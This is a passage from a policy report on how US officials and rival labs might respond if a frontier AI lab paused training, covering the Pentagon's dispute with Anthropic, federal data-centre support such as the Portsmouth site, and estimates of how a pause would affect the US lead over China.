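The clearest exception was the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. It was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April, according to an Axios report cited in The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*. In TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*, a source close to the arrangement says the model appealed to the agency because it would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. OpenAI could not have supplied a replacement under its agreement, which did not cover the NSA. But some NSA staff lost access to the later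 Mythos 5 in June, after the White House imposed limits, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Michael himself called Mythos "a separate national security moment" in May, because it was unusually good at finding and repairing software flaws. Officials who had declared its developer a security risk were willing to make an exception for the one product they could not easily get elsewhere. Competition with China gives officials reasons to keep buying from a company they distrust.

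For most civilian agencies, the interruption was shorter. The General Services Administration removed Anthropic from the government's AI site and its main purchasing list, then restored it after a court suspended the wider ban in March. By November, Anthropic was working with the federal government, many states and American allies in areas including social security and intelligence collection, its founders wrote in its share prospectus. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026) quotes the passage.

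### Whether the new models did the job

In March, the people who had to make the change were pessimistic. One IT contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. But by September, Michael claimed that military users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either.

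Neither man is a reliable judge on his own. The contractor was complaining about an unwelcome order, and Michael had helped to give it. They also spoke six months apart, and all the labs released better models in between, so both could have been right at the time. If Michael's users were comparing a new ChatGPT with the version of Claude the Pentagon had installed before the dispute, they learned little about the two companies' current models.

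The military's computer systems may matter more than its choice of model. One official told Vincent that with a personal Claude subscription he could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. He blamed the systems, which did not let him build agents or connect the AI to his inbox, limits that could have remained even if the Pentagon had kept Anthropic.

Two people told the BBC that some military departments had adopted OpenAI's tools more widely in recent months. So the substitute worked well enough for the Pentagon to carry on, though it has not published how much time and rebuilding the switch took.

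### From a refused use to a halt in training

| | Hydrogen bomb | Project Maven | Pentagon and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone held back | Advisers' support for a crash programme | Renewal of a contract | Permission for two military uses |
| Who gained | Los Alamos at first, then Livermore | Palantir, Anduril and others | OpenAI first, then seven more firms |
| How fast | New laboratory 31 months after Truman's decision | Within about 18 months of Google's announcement | Agreement the same day, removal in about seven months |
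| Did the substitute perform? | Poorly at first, well by 1960 | Well in the long run | Well enough, but without a public comparison |

When a supplier or group of advisers held back, it changed who did the work and when, but in all three cases the government still got it done. That should worry a lab that hopes to stop something dangerous by refusing to take part. The cases give much less support to the idea that the government's response speeds up the work. Livermore did not speed up the first hydrogen bomb, and in 2026 some Pentagon staff spent months replacing tools that already worked. The new contracts were also small compared with the labs' private revenue.

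A halt in training would give the government less reason to change suppliers, since the lab's existing models would still work. If the halt lasted three months, switching would probably take longer, and an agency's analysts would still be rebuilding their tools when the lab resumed training.

A year-long halt would be more dangerous for the lab. Its competitors would have released better models, giving the agency an ordinary reason to prefer them. Of the officials in these cases, Michael came closest to describing that situation when he referred to a supplier that "hadn't kept up with the frontier." His remedy was to hold contracts with several companies, which would let the agency move its work without hostility towards the lab. The lab would lose business to better models rather than to redirected support.

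The Pentagon's new arrangements also make the next replacement easier. In February 2026 it had only one model on its classified networks and had to bring in others. It now has agreements with several suppliers and experience removing a model from Maven. If one of those suppliers paused next year, officials might be able to move its work to another within weeks, at least for tasks that don't depend on tools built around one model. A paused lab could therefore lose its place sooner than the seven months it took to remove Claude.

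## Federal help with computing power, energy and sites

To speed up a paused lab's rivals, officials would probably have to help them get more computing power. The US government owns little of the computing power that frontier developers use, but it can help companies build data centres by offering land, permits, electricity, loans and investment. It can also license chips for export and let companies work with its national laboratories. Almost all of this help goes to construction, which a lab can continue while it pauses training.

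### Stargate

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump returned to office, the heads of OpenAI, the software company Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank stood beside him at the White House to announce Stargate, a venture to build data centres for OpenAI. The partners said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years, $100 billion of it immediately. SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, were to provide the initial equity.

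The government contributed no money. Trump praised the project and said he would use emergency declarations to help it get electricity. His support may have reassured lenders and local officials, but it gave OpenAI no legal right to land, permits or power. He was also backing one chosen group. Elon Musk, who owned the rival lab xAI and was then advising Trump, publicly claimed that the partners did not have the money.

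A president could endorse a paused lab's rival just as quickly, and could freely withdraw the endorsement. But the rival would still have to find investors, chips and a site.

### The permitting order

Trump's order of 23 July 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), offered more practical help. A data centre qualifies if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, or it protects national security. The secretaries of defence, the interior, commerce and energy can designate other projects. Power plants, transmission lines and chip factories that serve data centres can qualify too.

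Any company that builds on a large enough scale can meet the spending and electricity tests, so most of this help is open to all the frontier developers. The tests don't depend on whether a lab is training its next model. The order covers data centres used for training and for inference, which means running a finished model for its users. A lab that paused training would still qualify if it kept building data centres.

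The order relies heavily on FAST-41, a 2015 law under which a federal council publishes a timetable for a project's permits and presses agencies to keep to it. The council cannot approve permits itself. Trump also told the Environmental Protection Agency to loosen rules that slow projects, and asked the Commerce Department to start a financial support programme that could include loans, grants and tax incentives. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond cautions in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order to Facilitate Data Center Development* that many of these changes require new regulations, which take a long time to write and are likely to attract lawsuits.

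Officials have more freedom to favour particular companies when they allocate land. The Energy and Interior departments consult the Commerce Department about which sponsors should get sites, though the Pentagon must lease its land competitively. The order creates no right that a company can enforce in court, so a paused lab could not sue under it if officials stopped speeding up its permits. The lab might have a case under other laws if an agency refused a permit without good reason.

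Trump's order cancelled one that Biden had issued a week before leaving office. Biden had also offered federal sites for AI data centres, but he wanted the companies that used them to help the government assess the national security risks of models developed there. Trump's order has no such condition. Under a condition like Biden's, a lab that found a dangerous model and stopped to examine it would have been doing what the government wanted.

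### Who provides what at Portsmouth

The largest federal-site project is at Portsmouth, a former uranium-enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. The Energy Department had listed it among 16 possible sites for data centres, according to AP's *Trump officials announce 10-gigawatt data center, gas plants* (2026). Three cabinet secretaries travelled there in March 2026 to announce the project. One of them, Energy Secretary Chris Wright, said it would "ensure the United States wins the AI race".

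| Party | Role |
|---|---|
| Energy Department | Leases federal land to an affiliate of SB Energy |
| SB Energy, which SoftBank controls | Builds, owns and runs the data centre |
| OpenAI | Rents 17 buildings |
| Nvidia | Supplies the AI chips and guarantees part of OpenAI's payments |
| AEP Ohio, a utility | Builds transmission lines, which SB Energy pays for |
| Japan | Finances gas plants that the US government selected |

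The project will have at least 10 gigawatts of new generation, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. According to NVIDIA (2026), that is enough for 8 gigawatts of computing equipment, because cooling and other overheads use the rest. OpenAI will rent all of it. Both OpenAI and Nvidia say the lease is for 20 years, although Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) gives ten.

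Federal land is a smaller part of the project than the announcement suggested. The Department of Energy's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026) says the first phase occupies 189 acres of the government's site. SB Energy's *Portsmouth Data Center*, a request for help with permits, describes about 2,700 acres of adjacent private land. Salley (2026) found in *Beyond the PORTS Fence* that SB Energy had told investors most of the buildings would be outside the federal site. The government's lease may have helped the company start sooner, but the company had other ways to get land in Pike County.

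OpenAI wants the capacity partly for "frontier training" and partly for its products (OpenAI, 2026). It expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028 and the last buildings by 2032, and it pays for each part only once it is ready. SB Energy must therefore raise a great deal of money before it collects any rent, and its tenant's ability to pay depends on rapid growth.

Nvidia's guarantee makes that easier. If OpenAI becomes insolvent or fails to pay, Nvidia must cover up to $105 billion of certain lease and power costs for about the first 4.25 gigawatts. The guarantee takes effect in stages between 2028 and 2030, as the buildings open (NVIDIA's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*). Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia had considered guaranteeing about $250 billion, and that investors worry about AI companies financing one another's purchases. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says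 this deal is not circular, because OpenAI will pay the rent.

Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy. OpenAI also owns shares in SB Energy and holds warrants, or rights to buy more, with an estimated value of $5.5 billion, according to the Hindustan Times' *The $5.5 Billion Perk SoftBank's Data-Center Venture Offered to Land OpenAI*.

### What the government contributes

WCPO's *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio* quotes Tim Walsh, an assistant energy secretary, as saying the project involves no public dollars. That seems right for the data centre, since SB Energy does not expect federal financing for it. SB Energy has also promised to pay for $4.2 billion of grid improvements and part of the site's cleanup, according to the Department of Energy (2026).

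By contrast, the Commerce Department awarded the gas plants $33.3 billion in Japanese funding under a trade deal. Mint's *How a trade deal With Japan could change the face of US energy* explains that Japan agreed to commit up to $550 billion to American projects by the end of Trump's term in return for a base tariff of 15 per cent, down from the 25 per cent it had faced. Washington therefore gave up tariffs it might have collected in exchange for the money.

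Under the deal, the president must personally approve each project. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "Whatever Donald Trump wants to build, the Japanese will finance it for him." This is the project's most discretionary source of money, and it pays for power, which the campus needs most. Existing power lines can supply most of the first 800 megawatts, about a tenth of the total, but the other nine-tenths depend on new power plants and transmission lines.

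Mint also reports that the government, not the builders, will probably own the gas plants once they open. An official who controlled the power supply might then have some leverage over the tenant. The amount of leverage would depend on the power contract and on whether the campus could buy enough electricity from the grid.

### Whether a pause would put a site at risk

OpenAI announced its Portsmouth leases on 17 August 2026, during its summer halt, and paused training again in September. In October, Walsh promoted the project in Cincinnati. The pauses evidently did not lead the government to abandon the site, but they were short and OpenAI's builders kept working, so officials had little reason to reconsider.

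If OpenAI stopped training for a year, it could still use the buildings to answer ChatGPT users' requests or rent more computing time to businesses. SB Energy would still collect rent on each finished building. The public commitments that the Energy Department lists concern power, cleanup and money for the community, not what the tenant trains.

The department leases land to SB Energy, not to OpenAI, so officials could not evict the lab directly. They could delay the project, because SB Energy still needed a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers for work on its private land, and the gas plants depend on money that the president controls. But delaying it would hurt SoftBank, Nvidia, Japanese lenders and thousands of Ohio construction workers, and would not give any rival a building. A rival could move in only if OpenAI gave up or defaulted on some of its leases. OpenAI has a separate lease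 for each building, which might make it easier to hand over the buildings one at a time.

OpenAI's business partners have a stronger reason than the government to object to a long halt. SB Energy told investors that it is "substantially dependent" on OpenAI, according to Mint's *SB Energy heads for IPO*. If OpenAI lost so many customers because of a halt that it could not pay its rent, Nvidia might owe billions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has access to Trump, so a government might hear the case against a pause from the lab's own suppliers before any official had thought about China.

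If Anthropic paused, officials would have no capacity at Portsmouth to redirect, because OpenAI has already rented the whole planned campus. They would have to look at newer sites. At Paducah, a former enrichment plant in Kentucky, the Energy Department has picked power companies and the investment firm Brookfield as developers. For Savannah River in South Carolina, it chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease (Nuclear News' *Private-sector data center plans advance for Paducah and Savannah River sites* (2026)). No AI lab is among the companies picked for Paducah, so the developers may still be looking for a tenant, and an official could recommend one.

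### Loans, federal guarantees and equity

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal backstop could make it cheaper to borrow for data centres and chips. She soon said that OpenAI was not seeking one, and Sam Altman wrote that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had already ruled out a bailout, writing of the leading labs that "if one fails, others will take its place."

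Sacks was discussing bankruptcy, but the same reasoning applies to a pause. If the country has several strong labs and can do without one, officials have little need to spend public money on the others when one pauses.

The government lends to companies that supply AI developers with electricity. In autumn 2025 the Energy Department guaranteed $1.6 billion of borrowing for transmission lines owned by the utility AEP. It also lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy. A lab benefits from such loans only indirectly, because the power company is the borrower. A customer's decision to stop training a model would not put that company in breach of its loan agreement. The department could help a rival by approving a loan to its power supplier, but the lines or power station would take years to finish.

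An equity stake would give the government a more lasting interest in one company. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants that Intel had already won. Buying a similar stake in a frontier lab would give the lab cash that it could spend on compute anywhere. The stake could also bias officials, since the Treasury would gain if that lab took customers from a competitor that had paused. If the government owned part of the paused lab instead, it would have a financial reason to press for training to resume, but also a reason not to damage the company. The government could not take back the money it had paid, but it could sell its shares.

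### Chip licences and national laboratories

The federal government can also help labs build abroad by licensing chip exports. OpenAI and its partners are developing a Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, and American companies need licences from the Commerce Department to send advanced AI chips there. The department decides case by case, and under its rules it can suspend or revoke a licence without notice, so it could slow a paused lab's foreign data centres while approving a rival's. This is one of the easiest forms of help to withdraw. But a licence only lets a company export chips it has bought. It doesn't increase the supply of chips or help a lab whose data centres are all in the United States.

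The Energy Department's national laboratories have supercomputers, scientific data and experts on subjects such as nuclear weapons. In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to combine these resources in one platform for AI-assisted science. The next month the department named 24 organisations that would collaborate on it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI.

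Of the forms of federal help, Genesis comes closest to research on the models themselves. A partner might learn from data that its competitors cannot see, or get help from weapons scientists in testing a model. Partners can also supply computing power, since the department plans to use industry's resources as well as its own. The programme is for scientific research, and a company renting gigawatts of capacity would probably value the data more than time on a government supercomputer.

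A lab could remain a useful partner during a safety pause, and its testing staff might have more time. But officials can more easily leave a partner out of later projects than cancel a lease. Trump's February 2026 order against Anthropic also covered the Energy Department, which shows how quickly a president could interrupt such a partnership, at least until a court stepped in.

### Help for building and help for training

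A government can favour companies that keep building, whether or not they keep training AI models. In the following table, "building" includes installing chips and buying power.

| Help | Who can get it | What it supports | Could officials withdraw it from a lab that paused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal land | Chosen developers, or bidders for military land | Building | With difficulty once someone has signed a lease |
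| Faster permits | Any large project, plus some chosen ones | Building | Yes, before approval |
| Grid connection | Any large customer that meets the terms | Building | With difficulty, because utilities run the process |
| Energy loans | Power projects that the Energy Department approves | Building | Mostly before signing |
| Japanese funding | Projects that the president approves | Building | Mostly before payment |
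| Equity stake | Chosen companies | Whatever the company buys | No, but officials could sell the shares |
| Chip export licence | Applicants that Commerce approves | Building abroad | Yes |
| National laboratories | Chosen partners | Research and testing | Yes |

A lab would be more exposed if its safety pause also stopped construction. If it cancelled a data centre, a competitor might buy the land, grid capacity and chip orders it gave up, with or without help from officials. The lab might also have to pay for power it no longer wanted. At Portsmouth, the developer must pay for new plants and lines whether or not the data centre uses the electricity.

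Local governments also subsidise data centres. In November 2026, Pike County (2026) proposed to exempt each Portsmouth data centre from property tax for 15 years, in return for $1.5 billion in payments if all 17 buildings open. About $120 million of that would be due even if none opened. The county would earn more from a working building than from an empty one, but its income wouldn't depend on whether the chips inside were training a new model or answering users' questions.

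### What slows the help down

None of the computing capacity at Portsmouth will be ready until 2028, so it could not help a rival during a three-month pause in 2027. The schedule may also slip. SB Energy had no data centres in operation when it filed to go public, and The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* reports that the share sale may not happen until next year. Gas turbine prices are rising worldwide and buyers are waiting longer for them, according to Energy Connects' *Japan-Built Gas Plant Touted by Trump Would Be US's Largest*.

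Federal officials do not control all the permits either. SB Energy needs approvals from Ohio's environmental agency, and Salley found in October that some were still pending. In a poll of 1,000 likely Ohio voters cited by WCPO, 75 per cent opposed data centres in their own community. Campaigners want to ban data centres larger than 25 megawatts, and the Portsmouth campus would be about 320 times that size. A president's support might make a project more controversial among some Ohio voters.

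The electricity grid is another bottleneck. Large customers often wait years for a connection, partly because developers ask for far more power than they will use. When Ohio regulators approved rules in 2025 that made new data centres pay for most of the power they reserved, requests to AEP Ohio fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. That October, Wright asked federal energy regulators to speed up connections for large customers, especially those willing to cut their use when the grid is short of power. Such rules would help every large developer that accepted the terms, including a paused lab that was still building data centres.

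A rival with land and electricity would also need chips. Nvidia says OpenAI's existing and planned commitments amount to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment. The president could try to use the Defense Production Act to move another lab's order ahead of OpenAI's, but he would have to argue that this served national defence. Moving the order would also take chips from an American lab that was still training, so it would do little for the country's lead over China.

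How soon federal help affects a rival's models depends heavily on how close the rival's project is to completion. In the made-up case of the San Francisco lab, officials hurried through a permit for its competitor's next data centre. If construction had not started, the faster permit could save the competitor six months and still have no effect on its models until long after the pause. If the building was finished, the chips were installed and only a federal permit was missing, the competitor could be training on those chips within weeks.

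## How much ground a pause would concede to domestic rivals and to China

Even if officials get extra chips to a rival within weeks, the rival still has to speed up enough to outweigh the delay from the pause. This section uses published figures on revenue, computing power and the lead over China to estimate roughly whether it would, and how much ground the country would lose to China. Calculations below without a named source are the report's own.

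### Public and private money

The Pentagon agreements of July 2025 were worth up to $200 million per lab. The table compares that sum with private money. OpenAI's August figure comes from *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026), in The Business Times. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The September figure comes from Axios, which relied on unnamed sources. The capital spending figure is a Financial Times count, as reported by Tom's Hardware.

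| Private sum | Amount | $200 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's run rate, August 2026 | Over $40 billion | 0.5% at most |
| OpenAI's run rate, late September 2026 | Near $70 billion | About 0.3% |
| Capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026 | About $725 billion | About 0.03% |

These shares overstate the help, because Anthropic's agreement ran for two years and the department didn't have to spend the full amount on any of the four agreements.

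Money speeds up a lab mainly by buying compute. ChinaTalk relays an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, that should put them about 13 months ahead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds about three and a quarter months. At that rate, a rival that increased its compute by 0.5 per cent would gain about 17 hours.

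In the made-up case of the San Francisco lab, government help would bring the frontier forward only if it sped the rival up by more than two months. Going by IFP's estimate, the rival would need at least 53 per cent more compute than it would otherwise have had. This is a crude use of the estimate, which concerns lasting differences between countries. It probably overstates the effect of the help, since chips that arrive halfway through a pause have less time to make a difference. A contract could help the rival by more than its price if it persuaded other customers to sign, but one the size of the Pentagon's would speed the rival up by far less than two months.

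### Anthropic's losses and its growth

Losing the government's favour can cost a lab far more than the contract itself. Anthropic has said the Pentagon's blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA. Hegseth's ban on dealings between Anthropic and military contractors may have contributed by scaring off private customers.

Yet Anthropic grew very fast over the same months. In May, the French technology site Clubic reported Amodei as saying that revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80 times in the first quarter of 2026. That is roughly a tripling in three months. By the end of July, the company's annual revenue run rate had passed $65 billion, according to a source cited by Reuters in August (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026).

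Neither figure shows how much the exclusion mattered. The losses are Anthropic's own claim, made while suing the government, and they depend on a guess about what it would otherwise have sold. Some customers may only have delayed their orders. The growth doesn't show that the exclusion was harmless, since the company might have grown faster without it, and a court suspended the wider ban after a month. Anthropic also kept releasing better models throughout, whereas a lab in a long safety pause would have nothing new to offer customers who were already nervous.

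The effect on competitors depends on how much of the lost business they win. Suppose OpenAI gained $4 billion a year from Anthropic's customers, a tenth of its August run rate, and increased its compute in proportion. By IFP's scale, it would gain about two weeks. That is a real advantage, but the rival in the made-up case would need one four times as large to cancel the delay.

### How far ahead the United States is

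The most widely used measure of the US lead over China is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI. It statistically estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared on one scale. On this index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

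In Epoch's data, for example, the first version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, scored 144.0. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 that July, so China took about four months to match that level.

The gap between Chinese and American models seemed to be closing during 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind closed American ones. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In July the Beijing start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, which topped a popular coding leaderboard. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) concluded that China had shown it could close the gap quickly even if American labs pulled ahead again.

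That headline overstated the result. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published included none on cybersecurity, biology or serious mathematics. A preliminary estimate of Kimi K3's ECI score put the model 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

In the same analysis, the blogger distinguishes two ways of measuring the gap. The usual measure is how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. The other is how long Chinese labs will take to reach the present American level. The blogger's estimate of the second was much longer. At the recent pace of Chinese progress, a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 11 months after Mythos Preview launched.

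Both measures depend on release dates, and a lab may finish a model long before it releases it. Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Chinese labs tend to release their models sooner after finishing them, so ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead, for a total of about nine months. A pause would make the measured lead even less reliable. If a lab held back its newest model for safety, China would appear to be catching up even if the best American system was as far ahead as before.

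By late November the gap appeared to be widening again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that it was three to six months in September and could grow to nine. Seven months is a reasonable middle figure, though an official could find a respectable source for any figure from four to eleven months.

### What Chinese labs gain from American models

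Based on compute alone, China should be 13 months behind, but the measured gap is about half that. IFP estimates that Chinese labs make up about six and a half months through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* likens this to giving Chinese labs four times as many chips.

Distillation saves so much because a lab that trains on another model's solutions avoids most of the search needed to find them. American labs now spend more than half their compute on methods that let a model experiment until it finds a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. This shows that distillation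 works, but a model already close to the frontier has less to learn from a teacher than a small model does.

Chinese firms use the method on a large scale. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that five of them had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. The same month, the NSA and two other US agencies warned that industrial-scale copying gives Chinese companies "significantly shorter AI development timelines", as quoted in ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. Anthropic and the agencies want tougher measures against Chinese labs, and China's commerce ministry denied the allegations. But Reuters found independent evidence of the practice in more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

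Chinese labs also learn from the United States without using its models. Training data becomes cheaper a few months after American labs first pay for it, and ideas spread through papers and conversation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that the total benefit is somewhat more than six and a half months.

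Other observers think Americans exaggerate how much Chinese progress depends on distillation. Beren (2026) accepts in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that answers from frontier models are very useful when a model begins learning to reason, but argues that they are far from the main source of Chinese progress. Kyle Chan told a House committee that distillation can improve a model only so far and that Chinese labs publish genuine innovations, which American researchers recognise.

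Chinese labs do innovate. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* credits them with the world's best research on making models efficient. It also says that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would hardly let ByteDance move ahead. He reportedly also wanted to avoid angering the White House. Still, a company that thinks it has been following could decide to stop following, and a long American pause would give it more reason to.

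No one yet knows how fast Chinese labs would progress without new American models. Since the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI have hidden more of their models' reasoning and blocked more suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects them to find ways around the new safeguards. Distillers can still see the code a model writes and the tools it uses, which is often enough to teach their own models to program. To slow Chinese labs down, Anthropic accepted measures that may cost it 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue, or roughly $3 billion to $5 billion a year at its July run rate.

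### If every American lab stopped

The cost of a halt by all the leading American labs depends mainly on the lead at the start (*L* months), the length of the halt (*T* months) and China's pace once it has less to copy, relative to its pace now (*r*):

gap after the halt = *L* − *T* × *r*

If *r* is 1, Chinese labs carry on as fast as before, and a six-month halt cuts a seven-month lead to one month. If *r* is 0.5, they slow to half speed, and the same halt leaves a lead of four months. The table gives the result for other lengths.

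| Length of the halt | Lead left if *r* = 1 | Lead left if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 5.5 months | About 6 months |
| Three months | 4 months | 5.5 months |
| Six months | 1 month | 4 months |
| One year | China leads by 5 months | 1 month |

China would catch up after a pause of seven months at its present pace, or 14 months at half that pace. The result also depends on the length of the US lead, *L*. If China kept its present pace during a six-month pause, it would move ahead if the lead were four and a half months, but the United States would still be three months ahead if the lead were nine.

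The value of *r* would probably change during the halt. Chinese labs would start the halt seven months behind, so they could still learn from every American model released in the seven months before it. They would run short of new material only as they approached the level at which the American labs had stopped. A short halt might therefore shrink the American lead by almost the halt's full length, and China might slow down only towards the end of a long one. After a six-month halt, the remaining lead would more likely be one or two months than four, unless the labs' new defences against copying hold up.

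The formula also assumes that Chinese labs now progress as fast as American ones. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed models. At that ratio, Chinese labs would cover about eight and a half months of American progress in six months and finish ahead. But the open models improved that fast while they had newer American models to learn from, and Mozilla campaigns for open models. scaling01 found no sign on the ECI that China was on course to overtake the US.

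The forward-looking gap, which estimates how long Chinese labs would take to reach a frontier that stood still, is a rough check on the formula. scaling01's estimates range from nearly nine months, using the trends of the two fastest Chinese labs, to 11 months for the Chinese frontier as a whole. If American labs paused for six months just after releasing a model, they would still lead by about three to five months. That is better for the United States than the formula's result at China's present pace, partly because Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead when it came out.

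### If only one lab stopped

If the leading American lab pauses, the country's lead over China shrinks only until the next American lab catches up. If another American lab is already level, the national lead doesn't change and only the company that paused loses ground. If the next lab is two months behind and China keeps its present pace, a six-month pause by the leader would reduce the national lead from seven months to five. A six-month pause by every American lab would reduce it to one month.

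The second-place lab has often been close behind the leader. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, OpenAI's o1 led from December 2024 until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it on 31 March 2025. OpenAI retook the record 16 days later with o3. That November, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, ahead of OpenAI's best model at the time. Three weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, that gap amounts to less than two months, and the margins of error overlap, so it's uncertain which model was better. A year later, Anthropic had the best public model on another ranking, the Artificial Analysis index. Three companies have held the top position in about two years, although on two different scales.

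If two labs are level but one is improving faster, a pause by the faster one can still set the country back. In July 2026 scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's ECI scores were rising by about 18 points a year, excluding Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's by about 14. If the two started level and Anthropic stopped for six months, the American frontier would end up about two points lower than it would have been, a delay of less than two months. The difference would be larger if Mythos Preview were included.

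Given these numbers, officials who worry about China have some reason to accept a single lab's pause while opposing a joint slowdown, as they did in September.

The lab itself has much more to lose. Some of its customers would probably move to other American companies, which already dominate the market. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours. Some other customers would switch to cheap Chinese models, especially if they want to run a model on their own machines.

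### When AI speeds up AI research

Each month of a lead is worth more when progress is faster. According to scaling01, the length of programming task that the best models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a lab with a seven-month lead has models that can complete tasks more than three times as long as its rivals' models can. If AI systems began to do much of AI research and cut the doubling time to two months, the same lead would mean tasks 11 times as long.

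A halt by every American lab could concede much more ground if it came just as coding models became good enough to help build their successors. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese labs are closest to American ones in agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software by itself, and AI research is mostly software work. Chinese labs might therefore reach the same stage during the halt and then speed up too. In that case, the American labs would restart against competitors that were improving faster than *r* = 1 implies.

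Access to compute would limit how far Chinese labs could get with automated AI research during a pause. Automated researchers need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments. A lab that kept building data centres during its pause could run far more automated researchers when it restarted. Chinese labs would benefit most if the pause were long and they could also get chips.

### The November chip controls

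On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule took effect on 19 November and exempts companies headquartered in the United States.

China depends heavily on American chips. 80,000 Hours expects them to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese firms buy some of these chips legally and smuggle others, but they get the most computing power by renting chips abroad. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing with suitcases full of hard drives to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. Sending their training data over the internet might have taken months.

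The first reports suggest the controls are having an effect. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has allegedly delayed its releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and that data centres in the region have spare capacity. But the rule is only weeks old. The labs also tightened their defences against copying in the same autumn, so it will be hard to tell which measure slows Chinese developers more.

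The exemption may leave a way around the rule. Tencent has a deal to rent top chips from Oracle, an American company, and a rule on shipments doesn't remove chips already in Malaysia. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government had curtailed remote access, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, and that China had ordered few of them.

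Effective chip controls would reduce the ground a halt concedes to China, because they would widen the American lead and slow Chinese labs during the halt. If they raised the lead from seven months to nine and reduced *r* to 0.5, a six-month halt by every American lab would leave a lead of six months, one month less than today's average. Chip controls could therefore do more for a government worried about China than backing a paused lab's rival, which would not slow Chinese labs.

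Chip controls also carry diplomatic risks. Beijing said it would take countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead, and in October 2025 it responded to an earlier American restriction with sweeping controls on rare earths. Trump put off tougher chip limits before he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, and suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years. If he relaxed the controls during a long pause, American labs' lead would shrink faster than they had planned for.

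### How large a lead officials would want

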